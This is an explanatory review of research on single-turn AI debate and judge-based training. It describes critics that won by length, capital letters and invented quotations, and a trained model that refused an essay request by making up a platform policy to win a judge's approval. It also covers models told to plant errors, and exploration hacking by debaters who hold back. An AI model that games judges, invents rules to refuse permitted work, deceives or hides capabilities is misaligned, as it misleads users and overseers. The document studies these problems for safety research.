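The critique added about two right answers in every hundred. The answer key added nearly five, so debate recovered

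(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap. This share is less precise than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. If the true peak with a critique were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be 23 per cent. If instead the true peak with the answer key were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66 per cent.

The figures combine three runs without a critic, four with a critic and only one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. They also used the answer key to find the best moment of each run, so a developer without a key would not know when to stop training.

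For this reason, they consider it more important that debate kept accuracy at its peak than that it raised the peak. In a hypothetical run without a critic, accuracy might climb from 65 to 73 per cent and then fall to 60. The reward rises the whole time, so a developer who sees only the reward has no reason to stop at 73 and will probably end up with a worse model than a short run would have produced. If accuracy with a critic climbs to 75 per cent and stays there, any stopping point after the climb is about equally good.

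Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. Slower learning might also have delayed the hacking, so the critic may not account for all of the delay. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would show how much of it came from the slower learning.

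Some evidence suggests that the debaters had stopped improving and were not just learning slowly. The researchers matched proposers from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points. Critics improved during roughly the first 25 per cent of training, while later proposers tended to beat the same critic more often until about 40 per cent. After that, neither side improved consistently, and accuracy on unseen problems levelled off at about the same time. Slow learning also can't easily explain why debate reached a higher peak.

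Training the critic along with the proposer seems to have mattered. In preliminary runs, training with a critic that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than training without one. This conflicts with the simulated training on programs and puzzles, where an ordinary critic helped and a harsher one added almost nothing. This may be because a proposer in real training can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas the simulation could only choose among answers written before any such learning. The disagreement remains open because the fixed-critic runs were only preliminary.

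### Winning by length and emphasis

In early training runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer. The judge favoured long arguments, so the critic soon won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think the critic will hack the judge by default in debate training with current models unless the designers restrict the players.

Word limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, and runs with different limits behaved similarly, but the limits did not make the critic honest. At 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in capital letters that claimed a solution had a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw and demanded a verdict against it. The judge had already been instructed to ignore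 persuasive language, so adding similar rules to its prompt may not help much.

Changing the critic's instructions made no lasting difference either. Most runs used a prompt that called the critic an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another prompt told it to present the strongest case against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did with either prompt. It received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and this incentive outweighed the instructions.

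At the lower limits, the critic settled on two kinds of objection. Some critiques identified steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, and these often convinced the judge. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones, and these sometimes won one or two of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

A word limit also restricts honest critics. A hundred words are enough to point out that a cubic has only one real root, but may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long argument to a judge that knows less mathematics. Debate with a word limit is therefore safest on problems whose flaws can be explained in a few sentences, which was already one of the theoretical conditions for debate to work. Kenton and colleagues would prefer a protocol, or a stronger judge, that allows longer critiques without rewarding length.

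### When the judge cannot work alone

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge to see what happens when the judge depends more on the debaters. They switched off its reasoning and told it to reply in fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself.

The critic became much more dishonest. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections almost always concerned copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts were much less reliable than the ordinary judge's, though one critique still did better than none.

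The weakened judge did better when the debate had a third turn, in which the proposer answered the critique. The judge went back to discussing the mathematics, and the proposer nearly reached the accuracy it had achieved with the ordinary judge and a single critique. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from the extra turn, and Elasky and colleagues found none in their debates between untrained models. A rebuttal may therefore be needed only when the judge can't test the critic's claims itself.

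One published debate from the weakened-judge runs shows how a reply can answer a vague criticism. The problem was to find r + s, where y = ¾x, xʸ = yˣ, and x + y equals the fraction r/s in lowest terms. The proposer correctly found x = 256/81 and y = 64/27, which add up to 448/81, and answered 529. The critic called a derivative in the solution crucial and asked the judge to look at it carefully, but did not name an error. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer.

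The derivative was irrelevant because the proposer had found x by solving the equation directly. A judge who couldn't see this might have taken the warning as a sign of a problem with the solution, and in a single-turn debate nobody could have corrected the misunderstanding.

The rebuttals were also flawed, as proposers learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues say they had hoped for different behaviour from the debaters, but they consider the better judging a tentative point in favour of extra turns.

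The weakened judge with a rebuttal started out less reliable than the ordinary judge with one critique, but its reliability declined at a similar rate, and its proposer ended up almost as accurate. The researchers conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. If so, testing a judge once on a fixed set of answers, as most debate experiments do, could miss what determines whether training succeeds.

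### Smaller models and a critic with the last word

The other training experiment gave less reassuring results about the judge. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and its main judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems that is easier than the one Google used.

The researchers trained two versions of debate. The two-turn version has the usual design, an answer followed by a critique. The four-turn version adds a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic. With the Llama judge, both versions raised the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic did, but less than training with the answer key. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as judge, debate had no clear advantage, because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

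The evidence of judge hacking comes from the four-turn version. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more slowly. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, often calling it incomplete or not up to the standard of a proof. Sometimes it first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

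These figures are weaker evidence about a single critique. But the critic also speaks last in that version, and the researchers consider this advantage a flaw of both versions. A rebuttal helped Google's weakened judge in a debate that ended with the proposer's reply. Adding turns may not help if the critic still speaks last, because it can save its worst accusation until the end.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
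|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard, with room for the proposer to improve | Easier, and nearly mastered at the start |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or more than 500 words |
| Proposer with a critic | Slightly higher peak than without, then stable | Better than without a critic |
| Judge with a critic | Reliable for much longer than without | Increasingly rejected right answers (four-turn version) |

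Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems. The Qwen debaters could already solve and judge most of them, so the researchers limited their reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement, a restriction Kenton and colleagues consider artificial. The length of the critiques may also explain the difference. Google's critic also hacked the judge when its critiques had no length limit, and the Qwen critic could write several times as much as Google's length-limited critic. No experiment has varied only the problems or only the length.

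The Qwen results also come from a single random seed, in runs that cost about $250 each. The researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline without a critic. They treat the higher accuracy as an early sign that debate can work, and do not claim that it is the better method.

### Why the proposer can improve under a bad judge

The proposer kept improving while the judge was rejecting most of its right answers, because even a harsh judge can favour right answers over wrong ones. In the Qwen experiment, the proposer wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the software subtracted their average reward from each solution's reward, so only the differences between their rewards affected training.

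Suppose that four of the eight solutions are right, and that the judge, misled by harsh critiques, accepts only one of those four and none of the wrong ones. The average reward is 1/8. The accepted solution's reward of 1 is 7/8 above that average, and each of the other solutions is 1/8 below it. The four right solutions therefore average 1/8 above the mean and the four wrong ones 1/8 below, so training still moves the proposer towards right answers.

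If the judge rejects all eight solutions, they all score exactly the average and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. A dishonest critic is therefore tolerable only if it loses more often against right answers than against wrong ones. This may partly explain why accuracy collapsed in Google's runs without a word limit, where the critic won nearly every time.

### Models told to deceive

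Google's critic became dishonest because it was rewarded for dishonesty. Kenton and colleagues also tested the opposite case, where they instructed models to deceive but the rewards might discourage it. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, plant one subtle mistake that changed the final answer, and present the result as correct. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead the judge, either by defending a wrong answer or by inventing a flaw in a right one.

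At first the proposer did as instructed, though often clumsily. Some solutions ended in answers that their working did not support, and a few revealed the plan in text the judge could see. With continued training the proposer stopped following the instruction and solved the problems normally. Its peak accuracy came close to that of a proposer with the usual prompt, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error.

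Debate still did better after the proposer had recovered. Without a critic, the proposer first learned to ignore the instruction and then to fool the judge, as in the ordinary runs. With a critic, the judge was harder to fool and accuracy peaked higher.

The misleading critic never stopped inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing, and the weakened judge accepted its claims. The proposer still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This is the clearest evidence that a proposer can learn from debates with a misleading critic.

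Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a mild test. A model that follows a bad instruction will change once following it is no longer rewarded. A model that has acquired a goal of its own might give right answers during training and behave differently afterwards, and rewarding right answers would not change that. Two such models could also cooperate to fool the judge. According to the blog post, debate yields an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, so the method assumes that the debaters are not already colluding.

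### Whether a dishonest critic is acceptable

One interpretation of these results is Kenton and colleagues' defence-attorney view, that it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the proposer's first answers are right. The Qwen experiment fits this view, as do the runs in which Google's critic was instructed to mislead. A critic that attacks everything might even push the proposer to write solutions that survive unfair attacks.

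The competing view is that false critiques are a fault in the protocol, and any improvement in the proposer may be luck. The proposer improved while the critic was under control and got worse when the critic was not. Kenton and colleagues themselves write that the hacking "does not necessarily inspire confidence". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls debate training promising but lists judge exploitation as an unsolved problem.

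The evidence supports the tolerant view for mathematics with short critiques, but it does not show how to detect a critic that has gone too far on a task without an answer key. A developer could notice a critic that won almost every debate. But if the critic won 60 per cent of them, the developer could not tell whether it was finding real flaws in a weak proposer's work or bluffing against a good proposer. The researchers could tell because they had the answer key, and they also used it to learn which word limits were safe.

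Training one model for both roles may also undermine an aim of debate. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent models from learning to cheat, because a model that is often rewarded for cheating in training may come to cheat in general. Yet the critic gains reward by inventing quotations and bluffing, and it has the same weights as the proposer. So far the proposer seems not to have learned to cheat as a result, since its solutions in debates with the ordinary judge lacked the impersonation that appeared without a critic. The accusations in its rebuttals under the weakened judge are less encouraging. Separate models would remove the risk of bad habits spreading directly, but would need twice the memory.

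The Qwen researchers suggest changing the game instead, either by heavily penalizing the critic whenever the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, or by having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The penalty requires someone to decide which critiques are spurious, and a weak judge may be no better at that than at judging solutions. It also requires a reply from the proposer, so the debate would no longer have a single turn. Nobody has yet shown that either change produces an honest critic.

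### Persuading the judge of the truth

A critic might bluff because it can't tell which solutions are wrong. To check this, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly labelling a solution right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In another, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

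The model could therefore recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too slow to change its initial verdict. In terms of the five conditions, the critic could detect the flaw but had trouble either stating it clearly or getting the judge to confirm it. A critic that was better at finding flaws would not remove this limit unless it also explained them better. The difficulty may also help explain why debate levelled off below the accuracy achieved with the answer key, although the researchers say they don't know the cause.

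Scoring only the final answer made the judge's task even harder, as one published case shows. The problem asks for the smallest whole number n such that n, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. A proposer instructed to give a wrong answer chose 1024, although its own working had found no solution. The correct answer is 4096. The judge, which had no critic to help it, first miscalculated the eighth root and concluded that 1024 worked. It then ran into a contradiction, but convinced itself that 1024 was the known answer. It finally rejected the solution after noticing that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2.

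In that case, a critic could have shown in one sentence that the answer was wrong by pointing out the two equal roots. When a critique exposes only a faulty step, the judge still has to solve the problem alone. This judge could solve only about two-thirds of the problems, and probably a smaller share of the hard ones on which proposers make mistakes.

Researchers could instead let any serious flaw in the reasoning decide the debate. The judge would then have a smaller task, and the proposer could no longer earn a reward for a lucky answer. But a critic could win by complaining that a sound solution leaves something out, which is how the Qwen critic learned to attack right answers. Researchers would also need people or software to mark every step before they could measure the judge's accuracy, because an answer key covers only final answers.

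## Open-ended research and other work without an answer key

Research plans, reports and essays have no answer key like the one in the mathematics experiments, yet these are the tasks for which researchers most want debate. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether single-turn debate improves open-ended research, writing or work on value trade-offs. The nearest experiments have known answers. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were about scientific developments, but each question paired a true statement with a false one. OpenAI's 2022 simulation relied on flaws that people had planted in summaries.

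Kenton and colleagues call transfer to tasks without checkable answers the most critical question their results leave open. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls this transfer "a hypothesis warranting further work".

### What researchers want debate for

Kenton and colleagues name three kinds of task: summarising long documents or the records of a coding agent, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. Their blog post adds the quality of writing and other matters of taste. They also argue that people could not grade an agent's attempts fast enough to train a model, because a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. They expect developers to use current models as judges when training the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of grading the answers.

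Their main aim, as in mathematics, is to keep models from learning to cheat. If a coding agent edited the tests that grade its work and a critic reported it, the agent would not be rewarded.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points to creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where progress has been slower than in mathematics and programming. Developers train models for this work on human ratings, which are expensive, or on ratings from other models, which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

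Others are most concerned with alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Companies may soon hand much of this work to AI systems. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* warns that on questions that are hard to verify, models' persuasiveness may improve faster than their accuracy. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), undetected systematic errors in alignment research done by AI could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system it believes is safe. Training on human feedback would not be enough, because people's approval of this research doesn't show that it is correct.

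Some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates empirical work from conceptual work. Other researchers can repeat an experiment, but people test a conceptual argument mainly by thinking about it, which the essay describes as a weak test.

### One leak or ten small choices

Two invented research reports show which flaws a single critique can expose. In the first, an AI agent claims that its new method for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays raises accuracy from 81 to 94 per cent. The agent split the images at random into training and test sets. Many patients had several X-rays, so some patients appear in both sets. This data leak lets the model score well by recognising patients it saw in training.

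This flaw almost completely meets the five conditions for single-turn debate. The critic can explain in two sentences that the agent split the data by image instead of by patient, and that 38 per cent of the test patients also appear in the training set. It can find the leak by comparing two lists of patient IDs, and the judge can confirm it the same way if the agent has supplied the lists. The same comparison would show if the critic had invented a leak. Researchers can also plant leaks in sound reports and count how many the critic finds.

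Single-turn debate is weak at showing how much the leak matters. If only three of 5,000 test images come from patients in the training set, the objection is true, but fixing the leak would hardly change the result. The proposer can't reply, so the judge has to work out the leak's effect alone.

The second report contains no leak, but the agent made ten choices, such as which older methods to compare with, how carefully to tune them and which blurred images to leave out. Each choice is defensible, and each adds half a point to the new method's apparent advantage. The method therefore looks five points better than the old ones, although it is no better.

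A critic with 100 words can dispute one of these choices, which removes half a point but doesn't overturn the conclusion. It could instead say that all ten choices favour the new method, but the judge would have to repeat the study with other choices to check that, and a critic can make the same accusation against an honest report. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims may miss misleading framing and errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. They think debating each of the agent's actions while it works would help but might not be enough.

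The online version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubts that existing forms of debate will work for alignment research, because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as several experiments that share a weakness. Suppose five experiments support a conclusion and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five rely on the same scoring program and their errors come from that program, the chance is still 20 per cent. A critic can point to a shared program in one sentence, but it is much harder to show that five experiments share a mistaken assumption, or to say how much that weakens the evidence.

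A report can also be correct but unoriginal. If it claims to be the first to try a method, a critic can cite an earlier paper that did so. The critic has no comparable evidence to cite if the question was not worth asking. Like Barnes and Christiano, Buhl and colleagues worry that expert judgement can be hard to defend step by step, and they name research taste and research plans as likely cases. A critic could therefore defeat a good plan by demanding reasons that its author cannot spell out, and a dull plan could survive if it contains no false claims.

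Long agent transcripts mostly resemble the report with the leak, because the flaw is often one event that a critic can quote. Writing is more like the second report, because a critic cannot prove that a story is dull, though it can point out an inconsistency, such as a character who dies in chapter two and speaks in chapter five.

Kenton and colleagues list value trade-offs among the tasks that most need debate, while Buhl and colleagues exclude them from their proposal, which covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that where no objective truth exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell flattering or plausible arguments from sound ones. Their experiments give no reason to expect the reliability they found in mathematics to carry over to such questions.

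### Finding errors in scientific papers

Several research groups have tested whether models can find errors in scientific papers. These tests cover only the critic's side of a debate, because no judge reads the critique and then accepts or rejects the paper.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. He then tested nine configurations of general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with two commercial reviewing tools, on the altered papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests a checker for published AI papers on planted mistakes and on 60 unaltered papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that checks manuscripts, especially their references.

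| Study | Planted errors found | Findings in unaltered papers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 30 to 71 of 100, depending on the system | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | 54 of 90 | 263 of 316 (83%), judged by people |
| *sciwrite-lint* | 67 of 68 | 14% of 379, judged by a model |

The best score in Litvak's test, 71, came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a setting that lets it reason at length. It made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and at most about one in seven matched a planted error. Some of the others may also have been right, because the original papers had faults that nobody had listed. Systems that made more comments generally found more errors, but a critic limited to one short critique would have to choose among its comments, and the score doesn't show whether it would choose well.

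Combining critics helped only when they were different. All the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, but running the same model three times found no more than running it once. Litvak did not vary the settings that control how much a model's answers differ between runs, and doing so might have changed the result. If the result holds, a supervisor who can get several critiques should get them from different models.

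All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors registered their plan in advance and reported every measure they took. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A critic could describe this gap in one sentence and the judge could confirm it by searching the paper, so the hard part was noticing it. Omissions may therefore be where a better critic would help most.

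The checker in *To Err Is Human* found two-thirds of the planted mistakes in formulas but only 56 per cent of those in ordinary text. Human reviewers rejected only 53 of its 316 findings. The 263 confirmed mistakes averaged more than four per paper, but the reviewers considered only 86 of them substantial.

A final answer in competition mathematics is either right or wrong, whereas almost any long report contains some mistake. A critic can often find a real fault in a good report, and a judge who rejects every report with a fault would reject nearly all of them. The debate needs a narrower question, such as whether any mistake changes the main conclusion. *FLAWS* (2025) tests something close to this. It contains 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error that undermines a key claim, and a model has to locate the error.

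The tool *sciwrite-lint* found 67 of 68 planted fake citations and broken cross-references without a false alarm. When the researchers ran the whole tool on ordinary papers, a Claude model rejected 60 per cent of the findings it examined and was unsure about another 26 per cent. A test with planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how reliable a tool is on ordinary papers. These results are weak evidence about critics, however, because most of the false alarms came from searching databases for references by title.

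Litvak also says he doesn't know whether the errors he planted resemble those that authors make, or whether the kinds that models miss are common. He used a language model to decide which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of its decisions by hand.

### Fooling judges on tasks without answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on general instructions, including writing tasks, using another model's scores as the reward. The experiment had no critic, so it shows the problem debate would have to solve but doesn't measure how well debate solves it.

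The tasks had no answer key, so the researchers treated the verdicts of a relatively strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to act as judges by imitating its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then trained three other small models to earn high scores from these judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

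When the judges did not reason, the familiar pattern appeared, with the training judge's scores rising towards 9 while gpt-oss-120b's eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. When the judges reasoned, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. Training would have looked successful to anyone who had not read the answers.

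The answers were worthless. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade it to write essays. It then added a line suggesting that its response had ended, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers read more than 100 of this model's answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against such tricks, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still accepted the answers.

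The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It preferred the Llama model's answers about 90 per cent of the time, which ranked the model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The other two trained models did worse on this benchmark, so the result may depend partly on the starting model.

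Testing the judges in advance would not have predicted which ones were safe to train against. A non-reasoning judge that received a list of grading criteria for each task scored 89.7 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet training against the non-reasoning judge produced answers that gpt-oss-120b marked down, while training against the reasoning judge produced answers it marked up.

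A critic could easily have pointed out that the Llama model's answer contains no essay and that the user's request mentions no such policy, and the judge could have confirmed both points by reading a few lines. This fits the result in mathematics, where the proposer stopped impersonating the judge once it faced a critic. But the judges in this experiment could already see the refusal and had been told to watch for manipulation, so a critic's remark might not have been enough. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a critic.

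### Measuring success without ground truth

When no one has the answers, researchers need another way to tell whether debate has improved the work. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a smaller proposer and judge, and having a more powerful model that takes no part in training grade the results. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with much the same design, and the powerful model gave high marks to refusals.

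The small judges had learned from the powerful model's reasoning, which may explain part of this. When the researchers trained the small judges without that reasoning, the other models learned to fool only the small judges, and gpt-oss-120b marked their answers down. Tricks may therefore transfer more easily between a judge and the model it learned to imitate, and a grader unrelated to the training judge might be harder to fool. GPT-4.1 played no part in training and still fell for the trick, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. People noticed the trick only by reading the answers. This was easy with a refused essay but would be much harder with a subtle error in a 60-page report, and debate is meant for work that readers can't reliably check themselves. The most capable model also has no stronger model to grade it.

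Planted flaws, as in Litvak's test, give researchers a partial answer key. They can count how often the critic finds the flaw and how often the judge then rejects the report. These counts measure the critic and the judge, not whether the proposer writes better reports after training. Researchers can also plant a data leak far more easily than a lack of originality.

Another method is to wait for the consequences. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of a document describing a company's culture, which is hard to grade but might eventually affect profits. Similarly, a good idea for improving AI models should eventually raise their benchmark scores. The essay argues that alignment research lacks this fallback because some of its claims are unsafe to verify. For example, a company can't safely test a claim that a powerful system will never turn against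 its users by giving it the chance to do so. Consequences also arrive slowly and have many causes, so they are little help in judging which of 1,000 critiques was right.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a test in which models criticise each other's work and a statistical method turns the results into a ranking. The method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength and predicts that a contestant of strength a beats one of strength b with probability

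a / (a + b).

A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in 75 per cent of contests. Ranking models this way requires no answer key, only a record of who won. Using the ranking as evidence that debate works would be circular, though. If judges favour confident critics, the most confident critic gets the highest strength, and the ranking looks just as orderly as it would if judges favoured the truth.

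Researchers can also train and test on questions with known answers and assume that the results carry over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists this as one of two remaining options when direct human feedback fails, alongside better supervision methods such as debate. But this approach requires researchers to predict how the model will behave on the hard tasks without being able to measure it. Buhl and colleagues make a similar point about judges. Researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with the truth in mathematics, and elsewhere can check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, but they would miss unknown biases.

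Finally, experts could spend days examining a sample of reports. Litvak thinks this is necessary to measure false alarms in peer review, and the human check in *To Err Is Human* did it on a small scale. This is probably the most trustworthy of these methods for work that experts can still understand, but it helps least with work they can't evaluate even with plenty of time, which is where debate is supposed to matter most.

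### What a safety case requires of a domain

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe to use for AI research. They set this out as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their imagined system does research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. Developers send it questions, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre.

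The argument makes four claims: the system has learned to play the debate game well; playing well means answering correctly in all but a small share of cases; that share stays small during use, because debates about the system's work continue and the developers keep retraining it; and the setting can tolerate that many errors.

The last claim limits where the argument can work, because Buhl and colleagues require a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. If ρ is the most harm that one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, then ρk must be small compared with what is at stake. For example, if a wrong answer wastes at most one hour of a researcher's time and the company retrains after every 1,000 answers, the loss between rounds is at most 1,000 hours. Frequent retraining would not help if one wrong answer could lead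 the company to release a dangerous system.

One argument starts from the cautious assumption that any error the system makes is the most harmful one available to it. The argument is that sabotage takes several bad actions, and the system can't get enough of them past the debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage takes ten bad actions in one session, a session contains 2,000 actions and one action in 1,000 is bad. An average session then has two bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, only about one session in 20,000 has ten or more.

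But an average error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread. The same rate could come from 199 perfect sessions and one session with 400 bad actions. Resetting the data centre and retraining during each session should make it harder for a system to concentrate its errors in a single session. Buhl and colleagues still list coordination between sessions as a possible flaw in the argument.

Buhl and colleagues would also have a version of the model check each finished paper in several debates, and use the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a bad paper has a 20 per cent chance of passing one debate. If errors in the debates are independent, its chance of passing five in a row is about three in 10,000, though a good paper that passes 95 per cent of debates would pass all five only 77 per cent of the time. If every judge makes the same mistake, the bad paper's chance remains 20 per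 cent. Repetition doesn't remove systematic errors like this, and Buhl and colleagues consider systematic human error one of the hardest parts of the argument.

The safety case therefore favours domains in which each piece of work is small, has a factual answer and allows a step-by-step argument. Many actions in a long agent transcript fit this description, and so do routine experiments. A plan that commits a laboratory to ten years of work doesn't, because it is a single decision with large consequences. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. A company can tolerate a few wrong results among 1,000 experiments, but not a wrong conclusion that its next system is safe, and that conclusion may depend on those experiments. This is why *Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats the way results are combined as a separate danger from errors in individual results.

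Buhl and colleagues wrote their argument for prover-estimator debate, though they think its structure would suit other forms of debate too. A single critique has no defence comparable to prover-estimator debate's against arguments with hidden flaws, so a single-turn version of their case would need evidence that such arguments are rare in the chosen domain.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally. In industries with a long history of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system at release. The retraining that Buhl and colleagues describe answers part of this criticism, but it is only a proposal, and they say their argument is not strong with current techniques.

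### Debaters that hold back

The system may not have learned to play the game well even if training appears to have finished. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model sometimes shows. A critic that mentions data leaks in one critique in 100 will learn to mention them more often if those critiques win, but if it never mentions them, training has nothing to reward. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

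If the critic in a single-turn debate never pointed out test-data leaks, the proposer could keep leaking test data and winning. Both sides' rewards would level off, just as they would if the debaters had run out of ways to improve. In mathematics, checking against an answer key would show that accuracy had stopped short of what was possible, but a research report has no such check.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, and they call its absence a major gap in their argument. One of their ideas is to have a trusted model write many critiques of the same report. If the best of these beats the trained critic's, the trained critic is probably holding back. But the trusted model may be too weak to find the argument that the critic is avoiding. Another idea is to freeze one debater, train the other against it for longer, and see whether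 the frozen one starts to lose. That test fails if the model in training is also holding back, which could well happen when one model plays both roles. Buhl and colleagues expect researchers to need new methods that look inside the model.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested how hard it is to train such a habit away. In their first experiment, a fixed model answered multiple-choice questions and lied about half of them, and a small Llama model acted as critic. The researchers had trained this critic to accept the other model's claims about health, though it could answer the questions correctly when asked directly. They then rewarded it for catching lies, using judges of different strengths. A judge of strength c penalised the critic for accepting a health lie with probability c and otherwise rewarded it. The critic always earned 1 for exposing a lie, and on average earned

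1 − c

for letting one pass. With a judge that caught 10 per cent of these failures, honesty paid only 0.1 more than silence.

The critic recovered more slowly with weaker judges. With a perfect judge, it went from catching 8 per cent of health lies to about 74 per cent after 6,380 training steps. It was still improving at that point, while a critic without the habit had levelled off near 90 per cent. Two language-model judges did slightly worse than artificial judges with the same catch rate. The researchers suggest that a language model tends to miss the same lies every time, so the critic is never penalised for accepting them.

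This experiment is the closest evidence on single-turn debate, because the critic spoke only once. But the researchers had built the habit into the critic, which had no plan to protect it. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge is slow to remove a critic's blind spot, but not that models would choose to hold back.

The second experiment varied the length of the debates. A Qwen3 model that had learned to give wrong answers on every subject played both debaters. It was instructed to keep answering health questions wrongly and to answer the rest normally. Its accuracy recovered much more slowly on health questions, and longer debates slowed that recovery further, which is a point in favour of a single turn.

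The reason was that what the model learned on other subjects stopped improving its answers about health. Clever deception was not the cause, since the judges often noticed and penalised the wrong answers. Without the instruction, training on other subjects alone restored the health answers almost completely, but with it the same training barely helped. When half of the training questions were about health, models with and without the instruction recovered at the same rate.

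This is a concern for anyone who hopes to train debaters on mathematics and code and then rely on them for research plans, because a model that treats the two kinds of work differently, for whatever reason, may not carry over what it has learned. But both experiments used small models and quiz questions, and neither tested realistic countermeasures.
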